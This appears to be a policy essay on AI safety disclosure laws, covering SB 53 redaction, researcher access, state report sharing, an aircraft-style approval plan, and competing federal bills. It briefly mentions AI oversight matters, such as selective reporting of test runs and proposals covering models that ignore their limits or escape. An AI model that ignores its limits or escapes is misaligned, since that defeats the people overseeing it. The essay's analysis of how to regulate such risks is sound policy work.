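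Redaction lets the public see most of a document, but only if someone checks what the company removes. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this. The Ninth Circuit noted that Oregon, which collects reports from drug companies, had never released anything that a company called a trade secret. By May 2020 the companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and their trade association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Some of the claims were surely valid, but companies have little reason to be selective if nobody ever rejects one.

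Reviewing every redaction, as the European Medicines Agency does, takes a lot of staff time. An AI office could check a random sample instead and fine companies for unjustified redactions. It could also require them to state whether their conclusions depend on the redacted passages, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

The legal scholar Christopher Morten, who also helped write the plan for opening the FDA's files, argues for controlled access in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*. A trade secret loses most of its value to a company when a competitor uses it, so an agency can share the secret with people who don't compete with the company, such as academics and journalists, if they accept binding limits on its use.

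The US Census Bureau lets researchers study confidential business data without making it public. Researchers propose a specific project, swear to keep the data secret and work in secure facilities, and officials check their results before anything leaves. Anyone who reveals the data can go to prison for up to five years. An AI regulator could keep test transcripts in such a facility. Weights and weapons instructions would need tighter limits, because leaking them could do worse harm than helping a competitor profit.

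Controlled access also has problems. Many AI experts have worked for a developer or hope to, so the regulator would struggle to find people who are both skilled and independent. Slow systems waste researchers' time, as the remote desktop did for the team that re-analysed Study 329. Whoever chooses the researchers can also exclude critics. A good statute would set the criteria for access and let researchers publish their conclusions without the company's permission, after a check for secrets. It should also explicitly authorise the sharing, so officials don't have to guess whether it is legal.

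### Could the states share what they receive?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and each would learn more if they shared the reports they receive. Officials could check whether a company described an incident the same way to each state, and a state with no AI specialists could rely on another's. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel. This may be easier than building a new one, because New York put its AI office inside its financial regulator.

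California's officials have less freedom to share. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, lets them send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The phrase "state agencies" may mean only California's own. The permission doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risks, which the emergency office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. California would probably have to amend the law to share those summaries routinely.

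Every extra copy of a report is also another copy that could leak. A state that receives one may have a public-records law that does not exempt such reports from disclosure. States would have to agree on whose secrecy rules apply before anyone sends a file.

### The cost of keeping outside experts out

Sharing records among governments still leaves out outside experts, who have often found mistakes in companies' files. Researchers did so when they re-examined the Paxil trial, and METR has done so in AI. No outside expert has a right to see California's confidential summaries, so they won't get this scrutiny. Legislators may see only edited incident reports, because companies can have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it. That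 is especially true of the confidential parts, because nobody outside the government can notice if officials do a poor job.

Secrecy may still be justified despite this drawback if it makes companies more candid. The summaries began only in 2026, so there is little evidence either way. California could collect some by changing the law to let a few vetted researchers read a random sample of the summaries and the test records behind them, and count the serious errors that officials had missed.

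## Does disclosure work without the power to refuse a product?

Drug companies run large, expensive trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them. A law that copied the FDA's disclosure rules but not its approval power would require companies to disclose evidence without giving them the main reason to produce it.

A regulator that can refuse a product can make the company bear the consequences of missing evidence. If a drug company skips a study of heart risks, the FDA can refuse approval until the company does one. A law that only requires disclosure can make an AI developer admit that it never tested whether its model helps people make weapons, but the developer can still release the model the same day. The developer may even prefer not to run the test, because it might have to disclose an embarrassing result.

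Experience with drugs mostly supports the objection that disclosure works poorly without the power to refuse a product. The FDA, which can reject a drug, gets much more complete trial results than the weakly enforced public registry does, and companies often finish follow-up studies late once a drug is on sale. But the power to refuse a product only helps if the regulator uses it well, which the FDA failed to do with Vioxx.

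### An approval system for AI, step by step

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for giving a regulator approval power over AI. It borrows mainly from how the FAA certifies new aircraft, and it covers models that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. A new agency, the Federal AI Administration, would control each step.

| Phase | What the company does | What happens at the checkpoint |
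|---|---|---|
| Planning | Discusses the design with the agency and reports how much compute it will use | Projects below the threshold leave the process |
| Before training | Submits the design, data, training schedule, predicted abilities, safety measures and security arrangements | The agency authorises training |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model, and agrees safety requirements and a test plan with the agency | The agency accepts the requirements, the plan and the finished model |
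| Before release | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | The agency permits release under stated conditions |
| After release | Repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors | The agency can suspend or withdraw permission |

Before training, the company would have to predict how well the model will perform at several points during the run. It would have good reasons to predict accurately, because if it guessed too high, it would pay for security it didn't need, and if it guessed too low, the agency could pause the run. For example, the agency might step in if a model matched the best in the world after only a third of its training. Starting oversight before training also protects against theft, because someone can steal a model before its release.

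During training, the company and the agency would write a "certification basis", a list of everything the company must show before release. Aircraft rules are specific enough to require that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual design.

The company would then run the agreed tests. The agency would have full access to the model, so it could repeat a sample of the tests and add some of its own. *Certified Safe* suggests not telling the company which tests the agency will repeat. That would make it much riskier to report only the best of 20 runs.

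Nobody has a list of requirements like this for AI, and *Certified Safe* doesn't propose one. It suggests that early versions should rely more on general principles. Its figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 gives too flattering a picture of aircraft certification, because it leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

Parts of the plan are out of date. It assumes that developers release a new generation every year or two, but they now release models more often and get much of the improvement from post-training. A developer that retrained a model during the final review would have to repeat a large sample of the tests. The compute threshold would also exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. *Certified Safe* predicted this problem, noting that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (roughly, its weights)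 and that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion did better on a standard test.

American legislators have not given regulators the power to refuse an AI system, or anything like it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both supported licensing in testimony to the Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

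### The case for starting with disclosure

An agency that approves products needs a standard for deciding which ones are safe enough. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell discussed the difficulty of setting one for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites on the problem of writing a complete list of requirements. An agency that had to decide without an adequate standard might approve a dangerous model based on weak tests, and its approval could make people trust the model too much.

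The American Enterprise Institute prefers to begin with transparency, and Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment see disclosure as a way to find out which rules would work. The history of drug regulation only partly fits this approach. Congress required honest labels in 1906 and approval later, but it added the approval requirement because drugs had killed or injured people, not because it had learned from the labels what to require.

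Approval can also delay useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug amendments of 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than they helped them. His critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962. For AI, the harm from delay is clearest in computer security. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has described a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to fix systems before attackers have equally good ones, and a long review would use up part of it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, draws a different lesson, comparing this period with the limited time that legislators have to set safeguards.

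The cost of approval may also keep new competitors out. *Certified Safe* accepts that the process could be too expensive for small companies, which might need subsidies. A large company can spread the cost over many products, and it learns from each application what reviewers want, as large drug companies have done. This objection is weaker while the rules cover only companies that can afford enormous training runs, but it becomes stronger if legislators lower the threshold to cover efficient models.

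Disclosure may also do some good even if the regulator can't refuse a product. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A law that binds everyone keeps companies that already publish risk results from being at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. That is a good reason to expect the law to preserve current practices, but a weaker one to expect it to lead to new and better tests.

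Legislators could also give a regulator the narrower power to refuse an incomplete file. The FDA already does this with refuse-to-file letters. An AI regulator could keep a model off the market until the developer had submitted its test log, its results on a list of named tests and its release memo, without deciding whether the model was safe. The check might take days instead of months. It would remove the advantage of skipping a test, although a company could still run the test badly.

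### Three gaps between disclosing and changing anything

Research on mandatory disclosure is mostly discouraging. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies that research to laws on AI training data and describes a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap.

A law has a specification gap if the information it requires can't serve the law's purpose. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a company trained its model on her medical blog. California's AB 2013 requires the company to state whether its data include personal information, which doesn't answer her question. She would need a way to check whether a particular page was in the data, and according to Shen and colleagues, no current law requires companies to provide one. SB 53 has a similar gap because it is meant to reveal catastrophic risks, but its reporting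 rules require only summaries.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with nutrition labels, which many people have proposed as a model for AI. The FDA proposed standard labels in 1973. Its tests of random samples in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Shoppers can't sue under federal law, although competitors can. Food companies mostly police their own labels.

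AB 2013 has the same weakness. It names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may face a much more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law could cost less than complying.

The impact gap remains even if every disclosure is accurate and useful. People may not understand what they receive, as when American home buyers face up to 50 different forms for a federal home loan. They may also have no alternative, for example if every good model was trained on copyrighted text. Companies may respond in unwanted ways. After US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company risks less by declaring sesame than by not declaring it. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable danger, and readers could not tell which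 ones its tests had found.

Shen and colleagues studied disclosures about training data, many of them intended for the public, so not all of this applies to confidential test records. Trained officials should handle a long file much better than a home buyer. The enforcement gap applies most directly, since AI regulators have far fewer experts than the FDA, and even the FDA couldn't keep up with food labels.

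### When disclosure has changed what companies do

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found, as Shen and colleagues explain, that a policy works when people use the information to make different choices and companies then respond as legislators intended. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic and argue that most people neither understand nor use what companies must tell them.

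Nutrition labels have had one clear success, with trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Since 2006 the FDA has required labels to state the amount. Shoppers needed to understand only one number, and food companies could switch to other oils. Government researchers found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. The label wasn't the only cause, since some cities also restricted trans fat in restaurants and the press covered the danger widely. Disclosure also prepared the way for a stricter rule in 2015, when the FDA decided to remove the main artificial source of trans fat from food.

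Even popular disclosure schemes can do hidden harm. Daniel Ho found in 2012 that New York's letter grades for restaurant hygiene left inspectors with less time for more serious hazards, because they had to settle disputes over grades.

The readers most likely to act on AI disclosures are business customers, journalists and researchers. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries. If every developer reported how often its safeguards stopped the same set of attacks, a bank choosing a model could compare the results, which would give developers a commercial reason to improve their safeguards.

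Customers have much less reason to act on the catastrophic risks that the state laws cover. A programmer who switches to a safer but less capable model bears all the inconvenience, while everyone shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk of a pandemic. *Certified Safe* makes a similar point about developers, who collect most of the profits but bear little of the harm. Disclosure probably won't change much about these risks unless someone in government can act on what it reveals.

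### The federal government gets early access

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The resulting system has little in common with the FDA's, although federal officials compared the vetting of AI models with drug testing that year. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the order as a turn towards overseeing the most capable models, at least on national security grounds.

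On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

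The government now has early access to some models and has shown that it can take a product off the market, which gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. But unlike drug companies, AI developers have no public list of what would satisfy the government, so they have less reason to produce any particular kind of evidence. The public also can't tell whether officials found a real danger in a model or missed one.

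These events complicate the argument that approval power is enough to make disclosure work. A regulator with considerable power over products can still add almost nothing to public knowledge if it keeps its standards and findings secret.

### Three proposals for a federal law

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of their wider Great American AI Act (Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI published its own requests in September. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October.

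| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would disclose | Serious incidents, and proof of safeguards against models that ignore their limits | Information that outside evaluators need to assess models and practices | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public, incidents to the government, internal materials to auditors |
| Who would check | Independent assessors who meet federal standards | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Auditors with a federal licence |
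| Who could stop a model | Not specified | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act would probably give outsiders the most access to development records. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June draft behind it, under which all frontier developers would publish reports on their models and large ones would also publish safety frameworks. Companies would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive reports that auditors would need "sufficient access to company materials" and would send their audits to CAISI. How much the auditors could see depends largely on whether "sufficient" includes complete test logs and transcripts.

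The July bill requires these audits only of "very large" developers, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry had already complained about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules.

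Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluations, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audit at the lowest price. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

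The department would then have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. While a missing test hurts the company under the FDA's rule, it helps the company under a rule like this one, because the government has less evidence to show the court.

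An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since the June withdrawal showed how suddenly officials can act against a company. Hashim criticises the draft but considers its provisions on security, escaped models and the risks of automating AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

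OpenAI's proposal, written by Lehane, is a statement of aims, so it leaves more undecided. Its most specific request is that developers promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the company's demands, but Lehane mentions such a checkpoint only as OpenAI's own practice before wider internal use. Lehane wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but does not say who could order it.

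None of the three proposals would make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Both bills would block state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic told lawmakers that its draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaked draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for model safety, so if its disclosure rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.
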